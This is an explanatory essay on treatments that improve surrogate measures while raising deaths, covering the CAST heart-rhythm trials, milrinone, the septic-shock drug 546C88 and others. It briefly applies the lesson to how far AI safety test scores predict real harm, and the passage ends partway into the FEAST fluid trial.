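# Treatments that improve a proxy measure but raise deaths, and what they imply for testing AI safety measures

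## Surrogate measures, hard outcomes and why trials use both

Some medical treatments improve the measure doctors use to judge them, such as heartbeat regularity or cholesterol level, yet in trials more patients die with the treatment than without it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly rely largely on test scores to judge their safety measures, so the medical cases help show how far those scores can be trusted.

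### Surrogates and hard outcomes

A surrogate is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to obtain. The usual definition comes from Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whom Fleming and DeMets (1996) quote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. He defines a surrogate as a laboratory measurement or physical sign that substitutes for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions or survives". Examples include cholesterol, blood pressure, the shrinkage of a tumour on a scan, and the count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), the official American glossary, adds that a surrogate does not measure the benefit itself, and that people rely on it because they expect it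 to predict the benefit. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, similarly notes that lowering high blood pressure brings the patient no immediate gain in function or comfort, and that its whole value lies in preventing later heart attacks and strokes.

A hard outcome is an event that matters in itself and is difficult to misjudge, above all death. Ellenberg observes that every other outcome carries some uncertainty of measurement. Two readings of the same tumour can differ, and a laboratory value varies from day to day in the same person. Pain and breathlessness also matter in themselves, and Temple's formula covers them. But somebody has to rate them, and the rating can change when the patient or the doctor knows who is getting the drug.

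Trials that count deaths usually report all-cause mortality, meaning deaths from any cause, and not only deaths from the disease under treatment. Nobody then has to decide what killed each patient, and the count also captures harms that nobody anticipated. Fleming and DeMets give an example from an analysis by Gordon, who pooled 50 randomised trials of diets and drugs that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths ended 1% higher. A researcher who had counted only heart deaths would have concluded that the treatments saved lives. (Gordon's pool mixed diets, hormones and several unlike drugs, so the 24% is no verdict on cholesterol lowering as such. In a Scandinavian trial of one drug, simvastatin, cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths by 30%.)

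### How to read a trial that counts deaths

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so the groups are alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, including what nobody measured. If more people then die in one group, the cause is either the treatment or luck, and statistics can estimate how often luck alone would produce a difference that large.

Here is an invented trial of a drug that lowers some marker in the blood, with 10,000 patients and three years of follow-up.

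| | Drug | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Average change in the marker | −30% | 0% |
| Deaths from heart disease | 90 | 110 |
| Deaths from all other causes | 170 | 90 |
| Deaths from any cause | 260 | 200 |
| Risk of death over three years | 5.2% | 4.0% |

The drug changes the marker as its makers hoped, and heart deaths fall too, but total deaths rise by 60. The risk ratio is 5.2% divided by 4.0%, or 1.30, so a patient on the drug is 30% more likely to die during the trial.

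Most trials report a slightly different number, the hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which deaths occur at a given moment among people still alive, and the hazard ratio is the hazard in the treated group divided by the hazard in the comparison group. A ratio above 1 means more deaths with the treatment, and a ratio below 1 means fewer. If the death rate in each group of the invented trial stayed constant over the three years, the hazard ratio would be about 1.31, almost the same as the risk ratio. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) explains that the two ratios agree when deaths are rare and differ more as deaths accumulate.

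Researchers prefer the hazard ratio because it accounts for when people die. Trkulja and Hrabač (2019), in *Hazard ratio*, simulate a cancer trial in which 95 of the 100 patients in each group have worsened or died by the end of three years. The totals are the same, but half of the patients on the standard treatment had worsened or died within 6 months, compared with about 18 months on the new treatment, and the hazard ratio is 0.07. A weakness of the hazard ratio in long trials is that if frail patients die sooner in one group than in the other, the survivors in the two groups stop being comparable, so Dumas and Stensrud favour survival percentages at a fixed date.

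A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For the invented trial it runs from about 1.09 to 1.57. The logarithm of the hazard ratio has a standard error of roughly √(1/260 + 1/200), or 0.094, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of that logarithm. Since the whole interval lies above 1, chance is a poor explanation for the extra deaths. If the trial were a tenth of the size, with 26 deaths against 20, the hazard ratio would still be 1.31, but the interval would run from 0.73 to 2.34. The data would then be compatible with a drug that prevents a quarter of deaths or one that more than doubles them.

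The 95% describes the method. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* argues against the common misreading that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect.

### Why surrogates are attractive

The invented trial needed 10,000 people. A trial of the marker alone would need far fewer, and *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculation, gives two formulas we can use to calculate the difference. Both depend on the false-alarm rate the researchers will accept and on the power they want, which is the probability that the trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The conventional false-alarm rate of 5% enters the formulas as 1.96, and a power of 80% enters as 0.842.

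For a continuous marker such as blood pressure, the number of patients in each group is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the marker, a measure of how widely it varies between patients, and d is the difference the researchers hope to detect. Suppose the drug shifts the marker by half a standard deviation. Then n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.25, or about 63 patients in each group.

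For deaths, with a risk of p₁ in one group, p₂ in the other and an average of p̄, the formula is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Cutting deaths from 5% to 4% would prevent one death in five, which would be a large success for most drugs. To detect that fall, a trial needs about 6,750 patients in each group, or 13,500 altogether, compared with 126 for the marker. Every patient's blood pressure contributes information, but about 95% of the patients in the trial of deaths survive it, so the comparison depends on the few who die. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.5% would take more than 28,000 patients in each group.

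A trial with 63 patients in each group is large enough to prove that the drug moves the marker, but at these death rates only about three patients in each group would die. That is too few to detect a 20% increase in mortality, or even a doubling.

Real trials require similar numbers. *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial*, a comparison of intravenous fluids in patients with severe infection, would have needed 1,863 patients per group to detect a fall in deaths from 6% to 4% at 80% power. Its planners designed it to detect a halving, to 3%, which takes 1,001 per group even at 90% power. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer that might have needed more than 50,000 men if the researchers had judged it by symptomatic disease or deaths. They judged it by biopsy instead, which cut the number threefold. However, a drug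 could reduce the number of positive biopsies without sparing anyone illness or death, because about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer too small to cause symptoms, but only 9% ever develop clinical disease and fewer than 3% die of it.

A surrogate also changes sooner than a death rate, and it may be less invasive to measure. Ellenberg adds two reasons that apply especially to cancer. Many patients in a long trial die of something else, and many receive further treatments after the one under test has failed. Both make it harder to compare survival. If the drug works, patients who fall ill while a long trial runs also go without an effective treatment. Surrogates are common even in trials that set out to test whether a treatment works. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials, of which 17% had a surrogate as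 their main outcome. Only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

Fleming and DeMets think researchers should use surrogates in small early trials to find out whether a drug has a biological effect and is worth testing in a large trial. They think the large trial should then measure what happens to patients.

### Three claims about a marker

Much of the confusion about surrogates comes from conflating three claims. The first is that the marker predicts death, meaning that patients with a worse reading die sooner. Researchers can establish this by following patients without treating anyone. The second is that the treatment changes the marker, which a short trial of a hundred or so patients can establish. The third is that changing the marker with this treatment changes the number of deaths. This claim does not follow from the other two, and it is the only one that justifies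 giving the treatment, unless the treatment also makes patients feel better.

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A marker can predict death because it reflects how sick someone is, and changing the marker need not make them less sick, just as pushing up the needle of a fuel gauge does not add fuel. Or the marker may be part of what causes death, but the drug does other harm that outweighs the benefit. The first two claims held for the drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, but the claim about deaths did not, because the drugs killed patients.

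The Concorde trial of the HIV drug zidovudine shows a milder form of the gap between a proxy measure and patients' outcomes. Doctors already knew that a low CD4 count predicted illness and death in people with HIV. The trial randomly assigned 1,749 infected people without symptoms to take zidovudine at once or to wait until symptoms appeared. Over three years the drug slowed the decline in CD4 cells, leaving the immediate group with 30 to 35 more cells per cubic millimetre on average. But 175 people in that group developed AIDS or a related illness or died, against 171 in the group that waited. Counting only deaths, there were 95 in the immediate group and 76 in the other. If the groups were of about equal size, the ratio of deaths is 1.25 with a confidence interval from roughly 0.92 to 1.69, so the trial did not show that early treatment was harmful. But it removed the case for early treatment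 with zidovudine, which had rested on the CD4 count.

A proxy measure can also miss a real benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, have white blood cells that swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers expected the drug interferon gamma to restore this ability, and at first they planned a short trial that would measure only bacterial killing in the laboratory. Before the trial began, they redesigned it to count serious infections. Interferon gamma cut those infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures, so the trial as first planned would have led doctors to discard an effective drug.

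Blood pressure is the surrogate that doctors trust most, but even here the evidence about outcomes applies to particular treatments. Ellenberg considered the matter settled because trials had shown that lowering blood pressure prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a new drug needed only to lower it. Three years later, Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a guide to low-dose diuretics, whose effects on strokes and deaths large trials had measured, but warned that it could mislead for a new class of drug whose other effects were unknown. Their reading of the evidence seems better, since a trial measures the combined result of all of one drug's effects, and a second drug may share only the effect on blood pressure.

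### The corresponding terms in AI safety

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and carry out written instructions. In training by reward, developers score the model's outputs and adjust the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A safety evaluation tests, outside ordinary use, how often an AI system behaves unsafely. For example, testers may send it several hundred dangerous requests and count the refusals. The evaluation score is the surrogate, harm in real use is the hard outcome, and the treatment is whatever the developers did to make the system safer, such as using a particular training method or adding a filter that blocks certain requests. AI researchers have begun to draw this comparison. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot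 Prove*, takes from medicine the condition that a proxy supports claims about a hard outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 standardised safety tests and point out that a fall in a model's toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 need not halve the harm to users, because the relation between the score and real harm is generally unknown. Harm from AI is also harder to recognise and count than death, since it ranges from bad medical advice to a break-in at another company's computers, and few of these events leave a record as reliable as a death certificate.

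## Heart rhythm drugs after a heart attack

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and many survivors then have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that by 1984, studies of survivors had linked these extra beats to a fourfold higher death rate. Doctors particularly feared sudden death, in which the ventricles lose their rhythm and the heart stops pumping within minutes. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats very effectively, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. In the late 1980s they prescribed encainide and flecainide widely, while moricizine was not yet approved in the United States.

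Some doctors wanted a trial that counted deaths, but many others thought it would be unethical to give patients a placebo instead of drugs they believed obviously worked, as the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in the National Institutes of Health essay *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 review of the existing trials that found no sign that the drugs reduced deaths. Few people knew of a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a related drug, in which 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared with one patient on placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the investigators attributed the difference to chance and that the results stayed unpublished until 1993, after the drug's development had ended for commercial reasons.

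The earlier trials may have failed because they used the wrong drugs, the wrong patients or too few patients, according to the pilot study's record in CDEK, a drug database at Washington University in St. Louis. Believers in the treatment could therefore discount those failures. The pilot, which began recruiting in 1983, randomly assigned 502 patients to one of four drugs or a placebo for a year. It confirmed that encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed extra heartbeats, and it found no sign of major toxicity. But each group had only about 100 patients, so the pilot could easily have missed a doubling of mortality.

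### The run-in

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the full trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in June 1987. The plan was to randomise 4,400 patients, each of whom first had to pass a run-in period.

1. Doctors recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.
2. Each patient took one of the three drugs, and both patient and doctor knew which. A portable recorder then counted the extra beats.
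3. Patients qualified if the drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, the thresholds in the institute's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Otherwise they could try another drug, in an order set by chance. Anyone whose rhythm got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, left the study.
4. The trial then assigned each remaining patient by chance either to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo, and neither patient nor doctor knew which.

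By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 of them (75%) had been randomised, according to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989).

The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate, by suppressing the extra beats, in everyone whose deaths the trial would compare. Poor suppression could not explain any failure to save lives. The run-in also favoured the drugs by removing patients who reacted badly at the start. The remaining patients were fairly healthy. Only 3.9% of the placebo patients in the encainide and flecainide part died within a year, which *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes as low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors.

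Everyone in the run-in was taking a drug, so the investigators had no placebo group to compare deaths against. DeMets and Friedman write that the death rate in this phase appeared higher than expected. The trial as first designed could not show whether the drugs were responsible.

### A design that looked only for benefit

The CAST investigators planned a one-sided statistical test. A two-sided test at the 5% level divides the false-alarm rate equally between benefit and harm, so a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. A one-sided test puts the whole 5% on benefit, which lowers the threshold for declaring the drug a success to about 1.64 standard errors and leaves no threshold for declaring it harmful. The investigators argued that CAST was not meant to prove harm, and that a monitoring board would stop a harmful trial before harm was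 proven.

The independent board that monitored the trial disagreed when it met in March 1987, before the first patient enrolled. It raised the threshold for benefit to 1.96, which reduced the trial's power to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths from 90% to about 85%. It also added a matching boundary for harm. The board called this boundary advisory because it did not want to have to wait until the data crossed it.

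In September 1988 the board saw its first results, for 1,147 patients on all three drugs or their placebos. The tables labelled the groups only X and Y, and showed 3 sudden deaths in one and 19 in the other. The board chose not to find out which group was which, since 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end. The 19 deaths were in the group taking the drugs, and DeMets and Friedman note that the difference would have crossed the boundary for harm. However, some clinics had not yet reported all their deaths. With the late reports included, the count for the same date was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened within weeks or months, and doctors who already believed in the drugs would have had a reason to ignore it.

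The gap between the groups then widened. The board learned in March 1989 which group was taking the drugs, then asked the clinics to search for unreported deaths. In April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. By then the trial had recorded only about 15% of the events its planners expected.

### The deaths

The 1989 and 1991 papers give different counts because late reports added patients and events. Both papers cover only encainide and flecainide, with an average follow-up of ten months.

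| | Drug | Placebo | Ratio of risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1989 preliminary report: patients** | 730 | 725 | |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| **1991 final paper: patients** | 755 | 743 | |
| Deaths from any cause, with revived cardiac arrests | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) | 2.4 |
| Deaths and revived arrests from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) | 2.6 |

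In the preliminary report, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of deaths is 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a very poor explanation. There was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated for ten months.

Journal Watch (1991) and others describe the final figures as 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo. But the table that DeMets and Friedman adapted from the final paper shows that these counts include eight people whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest, seven on the drugs and one on placebo. Without them, the deaths are 56 and 25, a ratio of 2.2. The conclusion does not change, but quoting 63 and 26 as deaths slightly overstates the effect.

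Doctors had little warning that the drugs were dangerous, because patients on drug and placebo had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, non-fatal rhythm disturbances and repeat heart attacks. A doctor watching for side effects would have seen patients who seemed to be doing well and had few abnormal beats on their heart recordings before some of them died.

### Moricizine and the first two weeks

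The board let the moricizine part continue. Moricizine differed pharmacologically from the other two drugs, few patients had taken it, and its early results slightly favoured it. The investigators redesigned the trial as CAST-II and randomised patients to moricizine or placebo during the two-week run-in as well, a change that proved decisive.

By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly in those two weeks, and the board stopped the trial. The final count for the run-in was 17 on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The long-term phase included only patients whose extra beats moricizine had suppressed. In that phase, 49 patients on the drug and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, a difference that chance could easily explain, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

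Under the original design, the 17 and 3 deaths would have occurred before randomisation, and the trial would have compared only the survivors. It would probably have reported that moricizine had no clear effect on deaths. The first CAST may likewise have understated the danger of encainide and flecainide, but its run-in had no placebo group, so nobody can say by how much.

### How a rhythm drug can cause a fatal rhythm

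Each heartbeat is triggered by an electrical wave that spreads through the muscle as sodium flows into one cell after another. After a cell fires, it cannot fire again for a fraction of a second, so the wave normally stops when it runs out of muscle that can respond. Scar tissue from a heart attack can create a loop that includes slowly conducting muscle around or through the scar. A wave that travels round the loop quickly stops when it returns to cells that have not recovered, but a slower wave can return after they have recovered and go round again. It can then keep circling and drive the ventricles so fast that they hardly pump.

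Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, which slows the heart's electrical wave. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that flecainide lengthens conduction times by about 10% in a healthy heart at rest, but that the slowing increases with heart rate and is strong in tissue that already conducts slowly. Blocking the channels can suppress an extra beat or stop a circuit by slowing the wave until it fails, but it can also make a harmless circuit self-sustaining. A new shortage of blood makes a self-sustaining circuit more likely, because starved muscle conducts slowly and unevenly. A patient could therefore tolerate the drug for months, with excellent heart-rhythm recordings, and die when a coronary artery narrowed further.

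Several findings from CAST fit this explanation. Repeat heart attacks were about equally common among survivors on drug and placebo, but 11 patients on the drugs died of a new heart attack with shock (a collapse of the circulation), compared with 3 on placebo. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* (1991) reports that, months after the first heart attack, the drugs also raised the rate of death and cardiac arrest much more in patients with non-Q-wave infarctions. These heart attacks usually leave more living muscle in the damaged area, and that muscle can lose its blood supply later. The evidence is indirect. The trial's final analysis did not establish the mechanism, and the deaths from shock suggest that weaker pumping may have contributed as well as arrhythmia.

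Doctors knew before CAST that these drugs sometimes provoked arrhythmias, and the labels of encainide and flecainide mentioned the risk. *Effects of Na+ channel blockers on the restitution of refractory period* reports that sodium-channel blockers provoke arrhythmias in 1% to 8% of patients. CAST's run-in excluded people whose recordings got worse, yet the excess deaths occurred among those whose recordings had improved.

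### What doctors prescribed afterwards

*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the institute announced the results in April 1989. Many doctors were angry that they learned of the results from newspapers and television. The FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to reserve the two drugs for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, which CAST had not studied.

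Sales of class IC drugs, the subgroup that includes encainide and flecainide, fell by 75%. Sales of all class I drugs, the wider family of sodium-channel blockers, fell by only 12% in the following year. US doctors still wrote 5.5 million class I prescriptions in 1995, and the number did not fall to 2.4 million until 2000, according to AHRQ's *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*. Some of those prescriptions were for patients without the heart damage that made the drugs dangerous in CAST. *The Future of Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy* reports that other trials found more deaths with d-sotalol, which acts on potassium channels instead.

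Encainide and moricizine later left the market. Flecainide is still used, mainly for rhythm disorders in otherwise healthy hearts, and the FDA warns against giving it to patients with structural heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that CAST does not justify the guidelines' ban on the drug in every kind of structural heart disease. Only a minority of CAST patients had had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed, so the danger may be smaller in patients with a better blood supply to the heart. That is plausible, but the supporting evidence is weak. For example, *Use of class IC antiarrhythmic drugs in patients with structural heart disease* reports few cardiovascular deaths, but in a selected group who all had implanted defibrillators, which detect a dangerous rhythm and shock the heart out of it.

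### How many people the drugs killed

The most quoted estimate of deaths from these drugs comes from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) quotes his claim that "more than 50,000 persons died from taking antiarrhythmic drugs" during the two years of enrolment in CAST. *Testing Treatments* gives a higher estimate, that the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam war. About 47,000 Americans died in combat there, so this is roughly double Moore's annual rate.

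To estimate how many deaths the drugs caused, one multiplies the excess death rate by the number of users. The excess in the preliminary CAST report was 4.6 percentage points over ten months, or about 5.6 points a year. For 200,000 users, that gives about 11,000 deaths a year, with a range of 5,600 to 16,600 from the statistical uncertainty in the excess alone. The calculation assumes that every user faced the same added risk as a CAST patient, but many took the drugs for other conditions and some had undamaged hearts. Reaching 25,000 a year would require assuming far more users, or extending the CAST result to older drugs that the trial never tested.

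Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics. An extra 11,000 deaths a year would have added 4 or 5 per 100,000 Americans. The age-adjusted coronary death rate was 126 per 100,000 in 1985, before flecainide reached the market, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. A straight line between those two points gives about 117 for 1987 and 112 for 1988, the peak years for sales. The actual rates were 114 and 110, slightly below the line. Anderson and colleagues concluded from their own regression that the data ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

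That is good evidence against a large surge caused by the new drugs, but it does not fully answer Moore's claim, which covered antiarrhythmic drugs in general. Total class I sales were already falling slightly before CAST, so encainide and flecainide had largely replaced older drugs. If the older drugs killed patients at a similar rate, the switch would barely have changed the national figures, and the trend would already have included deaths from the older drugs. A few thousand deaths a year from encainide and flecainide alone would be compatible with both the trial and the national statistics.

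## Heart failure and intensive care: correcting an abnormal reading

Doctors treating heart failure or shock monitor readings such as blood pressure, the amount of blood the heart pumps and the gases dissolved in the blood. Patients whose readings are far from normal often die, so doctors have reason to correct abnormal readings. Correcting a reading can also harm the patient. The abnormal reading may be part of how the body copes with the illness, in which case correcting it removes a defence. Or the reading may be a real problem, but the drug or machine that corrects it does damage of its own. A trial that counts deaths rarely shows which of the two happened.

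### A stronger heartbeat

In chronic heart failure the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, and patients become breathless, at first on exertion and later at rest. Doctors grade the symptoms from class I (none) to class IV (present even at rest). The drug milrinone makes the heart muscle contract more strongly. Adrenaline normally does this by attaching to beta receptors on the muscle cells, which then make more of a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP. Cyclic AMP lets calcium into the cells, and the calcium makes them contract. *Use of Inotropic Agents in Treatment of Systolic Heart Failure* explains that milrinone blocks the enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, so cyclic AMP accumulates without any extra adrenaline. Milrinone also widens blood vessels, which makes it easier for the heart to empty.

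The early results were good. *Home Inotropes in Advanced Heart Failure* describes a study from the late 1980s in which a two-day infusion increased the heart's output and lowered the pressure of the blood backing up into the lungs. In *A Comparison of Oral Milrinone, Digoxin, and Their Combination*, DiBianco, Shabetai and colleagues (1989) randomised 230 patients and found that, over 12 weeks, milrinone increased the time patients could walk on a treadmill. The ability to exercise is part of how a patient functions, so this was more than an improved laboratory reading.

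In *Survival of patients with severe congestive heart failure treated with oral milrinone*, Baim, Colucci and colleagues followed 100 patients taking the drug. After a month, 51% of those examined had improved by at least one symptom class, and only 4% of patients ever stopped because of side effects. But 39% died within six months and 63% within a year. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the disease or the drug caused the deaths.

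The PROMISE trial compared milrinone with placebo in patients with class III or IV heart failure. *Effect of oral milrinone on mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (1991) reports that 561 patients took milrinone and 527 took placebo, all on top of their usual drugs, for a median of about six months. The death rate was 28% higher with milrinone (95% confidence interval 1% to 61%), and 53% higher (13% to 107%) among the sickest patients, those in class IV. Patients on milrinone also fainted more often, and 44% of them went into hospital during the trial, against 39% on placebo.

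The lower end of that interval is close to no effect, so PROMISE alone is weaker evidence of harm than CAST, the trial of heart rhythm drugs, but it is still good evidence against a benefit. Like milrinone, flosequinan improved the heart's pumping but raised deaths, according to a talk by the statistician Thomas Fleming that the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) summarises.

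The PROMISE investigators said the mechanism was unknown. A likely one is arrhythmia, since *Twelve-Month Survival on Chronic Continuous Milrinone Infusion and Proarrhythmic Complications* warns that milrinone can trigger dangerous rhythms in the ventricles and sudden death. Earlier survival studies in laboratory animals had given more favourable results than PROMISE, and the investigators suggested that in rats milrinone only widens the blood vessels. A letter in *Oral Milrinone in Severe Chronic Heart Failure* (Desjardins, Packer and Curfman, 1992) disputes some of their evidence but accepts that the drug does not strengthen a rat's heartbeat. If so, the rats had the vessel-widening effect without the stronger beat, which makes the stronger beat the leading candidate for the cause of harm in patients.

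Beta-blockers act on the same chain of signals in the opposite direction. They stop adrenaline from attaching to the beta receptors, so the cells make less cyclic AMP and the heart at first contracts more weakly. Doctors long avoided them in heart failure for that reason. Two large placebo-controlled trials published in 1999, MERIT-HF with metoprolol and CIBIS-II with bisoprolol, found fewer deaths among heart failure patients taking the drugs. Beta-blockers are now part of standard treatment.

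The usual explanation is that the body responds to a weak heart by releasing more adrenaline. The extra adrenaline helps for hours or days, but over months it overworks the muscle and provokes arrhythmias. If so, milrinone would add to the strain and a beta-blocker would relieve it. The two kinds of drug differ in other ways, so their contrasting results don't prove this explanation. But the results show that a drug's immediate effect on the strength of the heartbeat is a poor predictor of survival.

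Doctors still give milrinone infusions to some patients who are waiting for a transplant, or who are dying and want relief from symptoms. This is reasonable, because the drug may make them feel better. The case for giving it more widely is poor even in the short term. In OPTIME-CHF, a trial in patients admitted to hospital with worsening heart failure, infusions did not shorten the stay or prevent readmission, and they caused more cases of low blood pressure and of rapid rhythms in the heart's upper chambers.

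### Blood pressure in septic shock

In septic shock, a severe infection widens the blood vessels so much that blood pressure falls dangerously low. One cause is that the body overproduces nitric oxide, a gas that relaxes the muscle in vessel walls. The experimental drug 546C88 blocks nitric oxide synthases, the enzymes that make the gas. *Pressor Response to Noradrenaline in the Setting of Septic Shock* reports that in small studies of septic patients, drugs that block these enzymes raised blood pressure and cut the need for noradrenaline, the standard drug for raising it, by 40%. They also reduced the amount of blood the heart pumped.

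Bakker, Grover and colleagues (2004) reported promising results from a first placebo-controlled trial in *Administration of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor NG-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)*, whose full title includes the claim that the drug "can promote the resolution of shock". The larger trial that followed enrolled 797 patients at 124 intensive care units. Staff adjusted the dose to keep average blood pressure between 70 and 90 mm Hg while they tried to withdraw the other drugs, so blood pressure was an explicit target. *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004) reports that 259 of 439 patients on the drug (59%) had died by day 28, compared with 174 of 358 on placebo (49%). That is about one extra death for every ten patients treated (risk ratio 1.21, confidence interval roughly 1.06 to 1.39).

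The safety board stopped the trial early. According to *Association of arterial blood pressure and vasopressor load with septic shock mortality*, the trial ran between June 1997 and April 1998. The full report appeared nearly six years later, in the same issue of *Critical Care Medicine* as the paper by Bakker and colleagues.

Some simple physiology shows how a drug can restore blood pressure and still harm the patient. Average pressure in the arteries is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the vessels:

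pressure ≈ output × resistance

Organs need blood flow, and blood pressure matters because it drives that flow. Suppose a patient's heart pumps 8 litres a minute at a pressure of 60 mm Hg, which makes the resistance 7.5 units. A drug then narrows the vessels until the resistance is 12, and the heart, pushing against that load, pumps only 6.5 litres a minute. The pressure is now 78 mm Hg, within the trial's target range, but the body is receiving 19% less blood.

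The trial's findings fit this account. The treated group's extra side effects were mainly falling heart output, heart failure and high pressure in the arteries, including those of the lungs. A larger share of that group's deaths came from failure of the heart and circulation, and a smaller share from failure of several organs, the other common way to die of sepsis. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* suggests that the drug narrowed the blood vessels too much.

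Nitric oxide also has useful functions that the drug would have stopped. It keeps platelets from clumping and helps immune cells, and *Arginine and Citrulline and the Immune Response in Sepsis* adds that it directs blood to where it is needed within each organ. 546C88 blocks all three forms of the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. *Role of Oxidative Stress and Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Sepsis and Potential Therapies* argues that only the form that inflammation switches on produces harmful amounts, while the form in vessel walls protects the patient. It cites animal experiments in which unselective blockers improved circulation readings but increased deaths, as in the trial.

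Some researchers think the drug failed because doctors used it badly. *Bench to bedside review* mentions unresolved questions about the dose and how the trial managed blood pressure. A smaller dose with a lower blood pressure target might have done less harm, but a later trial offers little support for this. TRIUMPH tested the same compound, under the name tilarginine, in 398 patients whose shock came from a failing heart. Their blood pressure rose, but they did no better, and the trial stopped for futility.

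Low blood pressure is harmful in septic shock, and doctors still raise it with noradrenaline. The evidence against 546C88 applies only to one way of raising it.

### Fluids for children in shock

When a severe infection reduces blood flow through the body, a child's hands and feet turn cold, the pulse becomes weak and fast, and colour returns slowly to a fingertip after it is pressed. The standard treatment in rich countries is a bolus, a large volume of fluid given quickly into a vein. Maitland (2011), in *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection*, notes that life-support courses recommended up to 60 ml per kilogram of body weight within 15 minutes. The evidence for that advice was thin, and Maitland, George and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, trace it partly to two retrospective studies of 34 and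 91 children, all of whom had survived long enough to reach intensive care.

Most African hospitals had never adopted fluid boluses, so researchers could compare them with no bolus. The FEAST trial randomised 3,141 feverish children with signs of poor circulation at six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Two thirds received a bolus of salt water or albumin solution. The dose was 20 ml per kilogram over an hour at first, and was raised to 40 ml later in the trial. The rest received only a slow drip. All the children received antibiotics, and malaria drugs if they needed them.

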